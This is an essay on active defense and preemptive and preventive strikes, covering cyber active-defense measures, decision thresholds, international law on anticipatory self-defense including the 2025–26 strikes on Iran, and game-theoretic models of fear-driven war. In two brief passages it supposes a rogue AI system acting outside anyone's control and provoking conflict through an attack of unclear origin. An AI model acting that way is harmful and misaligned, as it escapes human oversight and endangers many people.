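# Active defense and preemption: when defenders act first

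## What it means for a defender to act first

Active defense means any action by a defender that goes beyond blocking attacks as they arrive. Examples include a company searching its own network for intruders, police arresting a plotter before the planned attack, and an air force bombing a weapons plant in another country. Passive defense consists of measures such as walls, locks, firewalls and software updates, which obstruct an attacker but do nothing else.

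The attacker picks the time and place, so a defender who only waits must be ready everywhere, all the time. If a city has a hundred railway stations and enough police to guard ten, an attacker can find the ninety unguarded ones by walking around. The threat of punishment helps against people who have something to lose, but not much against someone who means to die in the attack. *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by the American research organisation RAND, points out that the only time to strike suicide attackers is before they attack. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), from the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security at George Washington University, reports that security researchers generally agree the attacker also has the advantage on computer networks, where private companies now have to defend themselves against foreign intelligence services.

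A defender who acts before an attack begins is relying on a belief about what another person or government will do, and that belief may be wrong. There is little room for this mistake once an attack is under way.

### From a search at home to a strike abroad

The phrase "active defense" comes from the US Army. In the 1970s General William DePuy, who ran the Army's training and doctrine command, used it for a way of fighting that he drew from the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. Mobile units would wear an attacker down by engaging him repeatedly from new positions. They could counterattack, but only inside the contested ground and only against the attacking force.

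Security specialists later borrowed the phrase for computer networks, where it is much harder to say where the contested ground ends. In 1999 the web-hosting company Conxion, which ran the World Trade Organization's servers, came under a denial-of-service attack, a flood of junk traffic meant to knock a site offline. Conxion traced the flood to its source and sent it back, knocking the sender's own server offline. It is hard to say whether this was defense, because it protected the client but also disabled someone else's machine.

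The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security ranked active defense measures by risk. Low-risk measures include sharing warnings between companies, setting up honeypots (decoy machines that lure intruders so that defenders can watch them), and threat hunting, which means searching one's own network for intruders that no alarm has revealed. Beacons, which are code hidden in a company's sensitive files, fall in the middle. A simple beacon alerts the owner when someone tries to remove the file. A more aggressive one travels with the stolen file and reports back on the computers it passes through, so the defender is collecting information from other people's systems. Takedowns, in which defenders seize or disable the servers, domains or malware that attackers depend on, carry more risk, and the Center wanted companies to attempt them only in close cooperation with government. It placed "hacking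 back", breaking into or damaging outside systems without authority, beyond the scale and classed it as offense.

A similar scale exists outside computing, and the actions along it differ mostly in how much harm a mistake does. A hunt through one's own network that finds no intruder wastes some staff time. A takedown aimed at the wrong server may cut off uninvolved customers. Police who arrest an innocent man do him real harm, but a court can release him, whereas a bombing can't be undone. This is partly why RAND described arresting a terrorist cell before it attacks as generally an easy policy decision, given good enough information, and devoted most of its report to strikes against states.

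### Preemptive and preventive strikes

A preemptive strike is an attack on an enemy believed to be about to attack. The standard example is Israel's surprise attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. Israel's leaders expected a coordinated assault by their neighbours and struck first, devastating the Arab air forces.

A preventive strike targets a capability or rival that might become dangerous later, when no attack is imminent. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear facility in Iraq. Israel feared what Iraq might do with a nuclear weapon and believed it would soon lose its chance to stop the programme. RAND describes preemption as coming from a wish to strike first rather than second, and prevention from a wish to fight sooner rather than later.

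Preemptive and preventive strikes require the defender to know different things. Before a preemptive strike, the enemy's forces already exist, and the defender has to judge whether the enemy has decided to use them. This is hard because troops moving to a border may be a bluff or a precaution. Before a preventive strike, the defender has to forecast weapons that nobody has built yet, and tends to infer the enemy's intentions from a general view of the regime because there is no specific plan to discover.

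In practice, the line between preemption and prevention is blurry. The US Department of Defense used to define a preemptive attack as one based on "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent", a standard that few real cases could meet, and it removed the entry from its dictionary in 2011. It had already dropped its entry for preventive war, defined as a war begun in the belief that conflict is inevitable though not imminent, and that delay would be riskier. RAND thought the requirement of certainty too narrow, because a strike against an attack that is merely likely still has a preemptive purpose, whatever its legal standing. Governments also have a reason to call their attacks "preemptive", because preemption is easier to justify under international law. When the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, officials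 of both countries called the operation pre-emptive but had presented no detailed public evidence of imminence, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026). DT Next's *Laws blown up*, an opinion article critical of the strikes, reported that Israel had called them "preventive".

### A rule for deciding

The choice between acting and waiting can be written as a short calculation. It needs five quantities:

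- p, the chance that the threat is real;
- s, the chance that acting stops it;
- H, the harm the attack would do;
- C, the cost of acting in any case;
- F, the extra harm done if the suspect was harmless.

A defender who waits should expect to lose p·H. A defender who acts pays C for certain, still suffers the attack if the threat was real and the action failed, which adds p·(1−s)·H, and does needless harm if the threat was not real, which adds (1−p)·F. Subtract one total from the other and acting pays when

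p·s·H > C + (1−p)·F.

Solving for p gives the threshold, the degree of confidence a defender needs before acting makes sense:

p > (C + F) / (s·H + F).

Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and a defender's action would stop it six times in ten. Acting has a fixed cost of 5 and does an extra 40 units of harm if the target is harmless. The threshold for acting is then 45/100, or 0.45, because at that probability the expected benefit (0.45 × 60 = 27) equals the expected cost (5 + 0.55 × 40 = 27). On average, acting leaves a defender who is 60 percent sure 15 units better off and one who is 30 percent sure 15 units worse off.

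| Case (s = 0.6, C = 5 throughout) | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| H = 100, F = 40 | 0.45 |
| H = 100, F = 0 | 0.08 |
| H = 100, F = 10 | 0.21 |
| H = 100, F = 100 | 0.66 |
| H = 50, F = 40 | 0.64 |
| H = 200, F = 40 | 0.28 |
| H = 1,000, F = 40 | 0.07 |

The rows with a small F show why companies search their own networks on little or no suspicion. A high F raises the threshold towards certainty. Since s and H appear only as a product, halving how often an action works has the same effect on the threshold as halving the damage the attack would do.

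Doctors use almost the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives that point as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is to patients who have the disease and the harm is to those who do not. The defender's rule becomes the same formula when C is zero. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples: doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

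RAND's two main variables were the certainty of an enemy attack and the first-strike advantage, which is how much better off a side is striking first than being struck first (s·H − C in the notation above). RAND added in a footnote that a decision-maker also needs to know how much worse a strike would be than continued peace, which is C + F. That quantity was probably decisive in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to RAND, other options were worth trying because there was still some chance of resolving the crisis without an attack, and opening fire on Soviet forces was risky. If F is 10,000 in the worked example and nothing else changes, a defender has to be more than 99 percent sure of an enemy attack before striking first.

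The other hard case is a very large H with a low p, where the formula can mislead. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner argued that a rational decision on preventive war should rest on a comparison of costs and benefits, with no absolute requirement that the threat be imminent. Healy (2004), in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold*, quoted the argument and wondered whether it was a hoax. His follow-up, *Invading the Moon* (2004), passed on a parody in which an attack from the moon is wildly improbable but could end all life on Earth, so the expected cost of ignoring the moon men is enormous. The formula gives a similar result. With F still at 40 and C at 5, raising H to 100 billion lowers the threshold to below one in a billion.

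The parody shows how people can abuse the rule, though it does not refute it. Nobody can tell a probability of one in a billion from zero. F does not stay at 40 while H grows, because a defender who believes that civilisation is at stake will use more violent means, which do more harm to a harmless target. The same problems arise with any single rogue actor (a person, group or AI system acting to cause grave harm outside anyone's effective control) that might do damage on that scale. The estimate of p is also very sensitive to the base rate, which is how common real threats are in the group under examination.

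### What the rule leaves out

The calculation treats the adversary as fixed, like a disease, and so leaves out its response. The most immediate response is retaliation. Iran launched missiles at Israel within an hour of the February 2026 strikes on Tehran, the Mail & Guardian reported. *War against Iran* (Grunstein, 2026) reports that by early March Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, disrupting about a fifth of the world's oil flows and sending the price above $100 a barrel. *Iran’s Conditions for Reopening Hormuz and International Law* (Schmitt, 2026) discusses the conditions Iran was still setting in mid-August for reopening the strait.

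Grunstein, a retired attorney who supports the strikes, thinks the closure confirms that Iran had been about to escalate. This inference seems weak, because losing its leader to an air strike gave Iran a new reason to close the strait. We can't tell from the events alone whether the closure is part of H, harm that was coming anyway, or C, harm that the strike caused.

The formula also does not settle whose losses count. A strike can kill bystanders even when the threat is real, and those deaths count only if the defender includes them in C. The February strikes killed at least 115 schoolchildren at a girls' school in Minab, according to the Mail & Guardian.

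Striking first also does slower harm by setting a precedent. RAND expected other states to launch preventive attacks more often if the United States kept treating them as acceptable, less because they would imitate it than because the norm against such attacks would weaken and become easier for anyone to break. The harm comes years later and in other people's conflicts, so a government deciding about one target has little reason to consider it.

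Expecting a strike also changes what the other side does. After Osirak, Iraq worked to make its weapons programme hard to hit, and RAND judged that it succeeded very well, which means a lower s for the next strike. Seeing what happened to a neighbour leads some states to give up a weapon and others to conclude that they need it more, a contrast RAND drew between Libya and Iran after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An adversary who expects an attack may also strike first, and the economist Thomas Schelling modelled how two sides who would both prefer peace could frighten each other into war in this way.

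The rule also compares acting now with never acting, even though the defender can often wait and reassess. If the danger is distant, waiting does little harm and may bring better information, or the danger may pass. If the opportunity is about to close, as Israel believed in 1981, waiting means giving up the chance to act. In October 1973, Israel chose not to strike Egypt first because it judged that the political harm would outweigh the military gain. Arab forces then attacked, and Israel stopped them.

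Estimating these variables takes several kinds of evidence. Legal texts set out when a state may claim a right to strike, but not whether striking works. Formal models, and the laboratory games and war games that test them, isolate one mechanism at a time. Case histories and official inquiries reconstruct single decisions, while statistical studies compare many. Police forces and security companies have data on their own searches and takedowns, and exercises and real incidents show how defenders perform under pressure. These sources may disagree because each covers a different part of the trade-off over a different period, and none can record an attack that never happened because someone prevented it.

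RAND studied twelve cases from 1945 to 2002 in which a state considered striking first, and in eleven of them that state was the United States or Israel. It chose the cases for their relevance to American policy and warned readers not to infer from them how often such strikes succeed. Truly preemptive wars are too rare to give a success rate, because the political scientist Dan Reiter, whose count RAND cites, found only three since 1815. All such lists also omit covert strikes that remained secret.

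## When international law allows a state to strike first

Governments that strike first nearly always call it self-defense, because international law now allows few other justifications. Anticipatory self-defense is the legal claim that a state may use force before an armed attack on it has begun. Lawyers disagree about whether this right exists and how close the attack must be. Their arguments usually begin with the Caroline affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamboat.

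### The Caroline

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada, now part of Ontario, held an island in the Niagara River. The United States was officially neutral, but American sympathisers were using a steamboat, the Caroline, to supply the rebels. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militiamen crossed to the American shore, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it drifting towards Niagara Falls. One American, Amos Durfee, died in the raid.

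Alexander McLeod, a Canadian sheriff, boasted of taking part in the raid, and New York charged him with murder. Britain demanded his release, arguing that he had acted under orders. In a now-famous reply in 1841, more than three years after the raid, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster said that Britain itself then had to justify the raid. It would have to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the militia had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive".

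Webster's formula has three parts. Necessity means that nothing milder would have worked, and Webster asked whether the militia could have warned the crew or simply seized the boat. Lawyers now call the lack of time for deliberation imminence. Proportionality limits force to what necessity requires.

Webster was arguing for the United States, the injured party, so he had good reason to propose a strict standard. Read literally, his formula would rule out almost any planned operation, including the raid. The Caroline was already supplying an armed rebellion, so the case is also a poor example of striking before an attack begins. Britain nevertheless accepted the principle, though it insisted that the raid had met it. In 1946 the Nuremberg Tribunal used Webster's words to reject the claim that Germany had invaded Norway in self-defense.

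### Three readings of Article 51

Since 1945, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter has prohibited states from threatening or using force against each other. The Security Council can authorise exceptions, and Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". After Israel's 2025 strikes on Iran, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic set out three positions on this right, the news site Middle East Eye reported. Under the first, states may use force only after an attack has occurred. The second also permits force against an imminent attack, and the third extends to threats further in the future.

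The plain wording of Article 51 supports the restrictive reading. Outsiders can also check whether an attack has happened more easily than whether a government was right to fear one. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than a hundred mostly developing states, has repeatedly opposed any reinterpretation of the article. Opponents of the restrictive reading reply that an "inherent" right must be older than the Charter, so the Caroline principle survived, and that no government will wait to absorb a nuclear strike it can see coming. Some defenders answer that an attack has already begun once the missiles or bombers are on their way, but this does not cover an army massing at the border. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, expressly left the question of imminent attacks open in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua.

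The United States and several other governments accept a right to act against an imminent attack. According to a Middle East Eye report, the state acting first must have clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and only a narrow window in which to stop it. The best argument for this rule is that it allows force only when waiting would leave the victim defenseless. But the government that wants to strike judges its own evidence, usually in secret, and other states see that evidence only afterwards, if at all.

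George W. Bush's administration claimed in its 2002 National Security Strategy that the United States could strike first even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. Lawyers had traditionally looked for visible preparations, such as armies mobilising. Terrorists, or a state with hidden weapons of mass destruction, might give no such warning, so a government that waited for one could lose its only chance to act.

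In 2004, the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, rejected unilateral strikes against threats that are not imminent. It argued that in such cases there is time to take the evidence to the Security Council and, if the Council refuses to act, still time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. The Panel also warned that allowing one state to strike alone on such grounds would allow every state to do so. Its argument is weakest when a veto prevents the Council from acting. Even so, when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it relied mainly on earlier Council resolutions about Iraq in its formal letter to the Council, not on its 2002 doctrine of preemption.

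### How imminence stretched

The Panel accepted force against an imminent attack if no other means would stop it and the response was proportionate, and it kept "imminent" close to its ordinary meaning. A year later, the Chatham House Principles, which a group of mostly British lawyers drew up, made imminence depend less on timing. They treated an attack as imminent if further delay would leave the victim unable to defend itself effectively. They still required an emergency and a specific attack that the enemy was able and willing to carry out.

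Suppose a group abroad has finished a bomb and will scatter tomorrow, ready to use it in a month. Webster's formula seems to forbid a strike today, because a month leaves time for deliberation. Under the Chatham House test, a strike today may be lawful, because nobody will be able to find the group tomorrow.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a longer list of factors in 2012. They include how probable the attack is, how much damage it would do, whether it is part of a continuing pattern, and whether there will be a later chance to stop it with less harm. Under his proposal, a government need not know where the attack will happen or what form it will take. The British government publicly adopted this list in 2017.

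These factors resemble those in a cost-benefit calculation. The test is therefore more sensible for defenders but constrains them much less, because a large enough harm can justify a strike even when the threat is distant or doubtful. Bethlehem wrote his principles for attacks by non-state groups, which rarely mobilise in public. Extending them to governments with embassies and borders needs a separate argument.

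### Osirak as a precedent

After Israel's preventive strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The United States explained its vote in favour by saying that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the mere capacity to destroy another state does not justify force against it (quoted in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, 2026). The Council also held that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

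Votes like this show what governments will defend in public, but not what they privately wanted or whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi weapon. The precedent still matters in argument. In June 2025, Iran cited Resolution 487 in its complaint to the UN about the bombing of its nuclear sites, The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reported.

### The case for striking Iran

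Israel began its 2025 strikes on 13 June. Four days later, Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar wrote to the Security Council that the operation was a last resort against an "existential and imminent threat" and used the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. Stopping an imminent Iranian attack would fit the imminent-attack reading, but stopping Iran from building a weapon is prevention, which the Council had condemned in 1981. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June and, in a letter that the United Nations (2025) published, described this as defending Israel and itself after exhausting peaceful measures.

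Most scholars who commented were unpersuaded, and Milanovic called Israel's use of force "almost certainly illegal". Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, however, was open to treating it as lawful anticipatory self-defense. The law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen did not think an Iranian attack was imminent, but considered the operation part of Israel's defense against a war that Iran was already helping its armed allies to wage. Their position, which they restate in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), does not depend on imminence because a state already under attack is not acting in anticipation of one.

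This kind of argument had become more important by the time of the February 2026 strikes. American officials first offered several justifications. President Trump claimed that Iran was going to attack first, while the ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, pointed to 47 years of Iranian hostility. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, but later backed away from that explanation.

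The State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published the fullest version of the U.S. legal argument on 21 April in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that years of attacks by Iran and its allies, including the missile barrages against Israel in 2024, had started an armed conflict, and he expressly did not rely on imminence. In his view, the June 2025 ceasefire only paused that conflict, because no party had agreed to end it and all of them kept planning for more fighting. He claimed that a state in an ongoing conflict need not show again that an attack is imminent or that force is necessary and proportionate.

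For that last step Rubinstein quoted a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors. But Egan was discussing only the need to reassess imminence after a state has already lawfully resorted to force against a particular armed group. According to the critique in Just Security, Rubinstein extended this to a state and to the tests of necessity and proportionality, which the US government had said in 2016 still applied during a conflict.

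The same critic accuses him of confusing the rules on how armies must fight with the rules on when a state may use force. Capturing one soldier may be enough to create an armed conflict and make the first set apply. If any ongoing conflict removed the need to justify further force, a government could rely on one detained soldier to launch a war. Russia was already in an armed conflict with Ukraine before February 2022, and few lawyers would accept that this made the full invasion lawful.

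I find this objection decisive against the broad form of the argument, but a narrower form survives. If Iran's earlier attacks gave Israel a right of self-defense and had never really stopped, Israel might still have been exercising that right. This claim was weaker in 2026 than in 2025 because there had been ceasefires in between and the June strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, as Shany and Cohen noted. The success of the first operation therefore weakened the legal case for the second. Israel also seemed to be invoking a last window of opportunity again, eight months after the previous one, which suggests that the phrase does little to limit a government that can decide for itself when a window is closing.

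In a footnote, Rubinstein made the fallback argument that a state facing an openly hostile government can't be required to wait until a nuclear missile is ready to launch, because its last effective chance to act comes before the weapon exists. This is the best argument for prevention, and it is very hard to reconcile with the American position on Osirak.

### What other governments did

Scholars broadly agreed that the 2026 strikes on Iran were illegal, and over a hundred US-based experts signed a letter saying so, which Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn* (2026) reproduced. Governments were much milder. Canada and Australia supported the American action, and Britain, France and Germany first said jointly that they had not taken part, without calling it unlawful, as Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) records. Spain openly opposed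 the strikes, Italy later rejected their legality, and France criticised their legality while blaming Iran for the escalation. China and Russia condemned the operation, and the African Union condemned both the strikes and Iran's response.

On 11 March the Security Council demanded that Iran stop attacking the Gulf states and Jordan. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, and did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, AFP (2026) reported. Liberia voted in favour but, speaking also for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia, warned the Council against endorsing wider interpretations of Article 51, according to The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026).

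The resolution dealt with Iran's attacks on other countries, and the United States could have vetoed any text condemning its own attacks, so the resolution does not show that the Council reversed its 1981 position. Customary law changes when states act in a certain way because they believe the law permits it, and several governments that supported the operation avoided claiming that it was legal. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that classifying the events under international law would have little effect. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation did not comply with the rules but called it justified for global security. Such statements may weaken the prohibition by reducing the consequences of violating it, but they do not establish a new right to strike first.

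### Cyber operations

Lawyers developed these rules for troops, ships and bombs, but a hostile cyber operation may do no physical damage. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) is the most detailed attempt to adapt them. Schmitt and other experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The manual is not a treaty and does not bind states.

The Tallinn Manual counts a cyber operation as an armed attack if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional one. Killing people or causing serious physical damage would qualify, while spying or briefly interrupting a minor service would not. The manual's experts disagreed about whether crashing a major stock exchange would qualify. They all considered Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, a use of force, but only some thought it was an armed attack. Most states and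 scholars hold that a state may respond with force only to an armed attack, not to a lesser use of force, but the United States has long rejected this distinction.

Most of the experts adopted the last-window test for imminence, and they distinguished between two kinds of hidden malware. A logic bomb, which goes off by itself when certain conditions arise, can amount to an imminent attack if those conditions are likely to occur and the damage would be severe enough. Malware that waits for a remote command does not make an attack imminent if the intruder is only acquiring the ability to attack later. If the intruder has decided to use it, the victim may act once it would lose its chance to defend itself by waiting longer. The code might be identical in both cases, so the victim has to find out whether the intruder has decided to attack.

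Most hostile cyber activity falls far below this level, and the legal question is then whether the defender's own operation is unlawful. Entering a server in another country may violate that country's sovereignty. The Manual treats it as a violation if the operation causes physical damage or loss of function there, or interferes with government functions. Britain argued in 2018 that there is no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations, so only the narrower bans on force and coercive intervention apply. France said in 2019 that unauthorised penetration of French systems could itself breach its sovereignty.

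If the operation violates sovereignty, the defender needs a legal excuse. The main one is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state uses to press the wrongdoer to stop. The plea of necessity is a narrower exception for emergencies.

| Legal ground | What must be true | Can a state act before the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | An armed attack is under way or, on the wider readings, imminent | Yes, if the attack is imminent |
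| Countermeasure | Another state has already broken an obligation it owes the victim | No |
| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest, and there is no other way to protect it | Yes, whoever is responsible |

A countermeasure must be proportionate and, on the majority view, must not involve force. Only states can take countermeasures, so a company cannot use this excuse to justify hacking its attacker back. A government that acts against the wrong state is itself liable for the breach. A state can plead necessity without knowing who is behind the threat, which helps against criminals and unknown intruders. The plea fails if the state's action seriously damages another state's essential interests.

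None of these grounds fits well when a government wants to disable a criminal server abroad before an ordinary intrusion begins. The threatened harm is too small to justify self-defense or a plea of necessity, and no state has yet done anything that would permit a countermeasure. The government can ask the host country for consent, or it can take the British view that the operation would not breach sovereignty and so needs no legal excuse.

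## How fear of being struck first can start a fight: models, laboratory games and war games

A right to strike before an imminent attack causes trouble when both sides in a quarrel claim it. Each may be correct that the other is about to attack, and each may be preparing only because the other is. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gives the example of an armed householder who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would be glad to let him. But the burglar may fire first because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, or because he thinks the householder believes the burglar wants to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

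In this situation, the chance of an attack depends partly on what the adversary expects the defender to do, whereas the cost-benefit rule took that chance as given.

### When fear justifies a strike

Suppose two sides each choose between striking and waiting. Peace costs nothing, and the other outcomes cost a side:

- a, if it strikes first while the other side waits;
- b, if the other side strikes first;
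- m, if both attack at once.

Suffering a surprise attack is worse than fighting on equal terms, so b is larger than m. Let q be one side's estimate of the chance that the other will strike. A side that waits expects to lose q·b. A side that strikes expects to lose q·m + (1−q)·a. Striking is cheaper when

q·b > q·m + (1−q)·a,

which rearranges to

q > a / (a + b − m).

Schelling wrote the same condition in terms of odds. A side should strike once the odds of an enemy attack exceed a/(b − m), the loss from attacking needlessly divided by the loss from wrongly holding back.

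If a = 20, b = 100 and m = 60, the threshold is 20/60, or one third. At that estimate, both choices lead to an average loss of 33.3. If both sides then acquire faster missiles, so that the victim of a surprise attack loses 140, the first-strike advantage, b − a, rises from 80 to 120 and the threshold falls to 20/100, or one fifth. Both sides still prefer peace to every other outcome, but a government that would have tolerated a 25 percent risk of attack will now strike first.

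### How fear feeds on itself

Governments differ in how much danger they will tolerate. Suppose 5 percent of a large group of governments would strike a rival whatever the rival did. The others have a wide range of thresholds, so each 10-point rise in fear leads another 8 percent of the group to strike. If q is the level of fear on a scale from 0 to 1, the share that strikes is 0.05 + 0.8q.

If every government fears only the 5 percent that are truly aggressive, 9 percent will strike. Once governments realise this, they expect 9 percent to strike, and 12.2 percent will, then 14.8 percent. The process stops when the share expected to strike, q, equals the share that does, at q = 0.05 + 0.8q, which gives 25 percent. At that point, four in five of the governments that strike would have preferred peace.

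| Share that would strike anyway | Extra strikers per extra point of fear | Share that strikes in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 25% |
| 5% | 0.9 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 50% |

A government with a threshold of one fifth would ignore the original 5 percent but not the 25 percent that fear makes of it.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the RAND paper that became a chapter of his book, asked whether two perfectly rational players could fall into this kind of spiral. His answer was mostly no. He gave each player a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or accident, and chose payoffs that made attacking worthwhile only if the other player's chance of attacking was above one half. When the chance of a mistaken attack was 20 percent on each side, both players could see that neither had reason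 to strike, so they held back and their fear of each other added no danger. When it was 80 percent for one player and 20 percent for the other, both attacked, because the player facing the 80 percent risk had good reason to strike and the other knew it. The danger either stayed at its original level or jumped to certainty.

Schelling then looked for conditions that would produce a gradual spiral. One is nervousness, because a frightened man is more likely to fire and his fright is visible. Another is a committee whose members have different thresholds, so more of them vote to attack as the danger rises.

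His third case was an unreliable warning system, which can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. On a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and loosens its own rules, leaving both in more danger than if they had kept stricter rules. In the simplest version of the model, with equally trustworthy sides and identical equipment, both would do best with no warning systems at all. But they could not enforce an agreement on alert levels, because neither can see the other's instructions to its officers.

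Schelling therefore suggested that a government could visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or pay for its rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

The same problem can arise between defenders on the same side. Two armed watchmen patrolling a dark building would both be safer if they agreed to be slower to shoot, because the person either one meets may be the other watchman. Schelling also cited work by Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian scholar, on how a third party could provoke a war between two others with an attack of unclear origin. A rogue actor could do this even if it were much weaker than either side.

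### Why some weapons calm and others alarm

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2010) shows when the usual argument for deterrence fails. That argument is that more destructive weapons make war less attractive. In the paper's model, two groups decide in every period whether to stay peaceful or attack, and any attack ends the peace. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, it can last provided only that attacking a peaceful neighbour is worse for a group than staying peaceful, meaning that a is positive in the notation above.

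The economists then gave each group its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. However small the inaccuracy, peace survives only if a is larger than b − m, which is the same as a threshold above one half. Neither group can be sure of the other's estimate, so peace has to be worth choosing even if there is a 50% chance that the other will attack. In the worked example, a is 20 and b − m is 40, so the two sides would fight even though both prefer peace, because neither could rely on the other.

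Weapons raise a, because they make war hurt the attacker more, but they may raise b − m even faster if they are especially deadly to a side caught unprepared. The invented figures below show the pattern.

| Weapons | a | m | b | Threshold | Does peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Machine guns | 25 | 60 | 110 | 0.33 | No |
| Large nuclear arsenals | 950 | 990 | 1,000 | 0.99 | Yes |

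Chassang and Padró i Miquel offered this as a reason why people credit nuclear weapons with preventing direct war between the superpowers but blame semi-automatic weapons for fuelling civil wars in Africa. The nuclear result depends on their assumption that surprise matters very little once arsenals are huge. If one side could destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground, a would fall sharply, lowering the threshold.

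The model also implies that unequal strength can help keep the peace. A very strong group has little to fear from a weak one, and the weak one gains little by striking first. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter an attack.

Fear can make a side more aggressive or more cautious. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), one side's aggressiveness encourages the other's only when conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise a more aggressive opponent makes a side more cautious, as a driver gives way to someone who clearly won't stop.

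### Wars that don't need a fear of surprise

A preventive strike has a different logic, which applies even if both sides know everything and surprise brings no advantage. War is expensive, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's summary, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies three things that could stop them: private information, a prize that the parties can't divide, or a commitment problem, which arises when a government cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later want to break.

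Shifting power creates a commitment problem. Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide 100 units of wealth a year for two years. A war in the first year would give the winner everything in both years and cost each side 10 units. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning in the first year but only a 30 percent chance in the second.

If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it keeps the peace, the most it can receive this year is 100. Next year the rising state has to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. That totals 120, so the declining state fights. Both would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 100 this year and 40 next year. It would receive 140, and the rising state would receive 60 instead of the 50 it expects from war. But nobody can make the rising state give up the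 40 once it is strong.

If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 percent, it could expect 40 next year even without a promise, and peace would hold. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested a similar two-stage bargaining game in the laboratory. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself. Communication and repeated play also reduced the number of wars.

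According to Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, the main issue in these cases is power, and the particular dispute is secondary. He treats Fearon's 1995 article and a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the formal basis for the idea. Fear of a surprise attack and fear of a rival's future power need different remedies. Better radar or a hotline may calm two governments that fear a surprise attack, but neither helps a government that sees no reason to trust its rival in ten years' time. That government needs a limit on the rival's future power or an outsider who can enforce a bargain. Israel bombed Osirak because it feared Iraq's future power, since Iraq had no nuclear bomb at the time.

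### How often governments strike out of fear

In 1995, Reiter counted three preemptive wars: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War. Bargaining theory helps explain why there are so few. According to *Preemptive War*, a set of course notes from Game Theory 101, a first-strike advantage causes a preemptive war only if it outweighs the costs of fighting, leaving no settlement that both sides prefer to war. First-strike advantages are rarely that large. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of possible settlements, so it can contribute to wars that start for other reasons and that nobody would count as preemptive.

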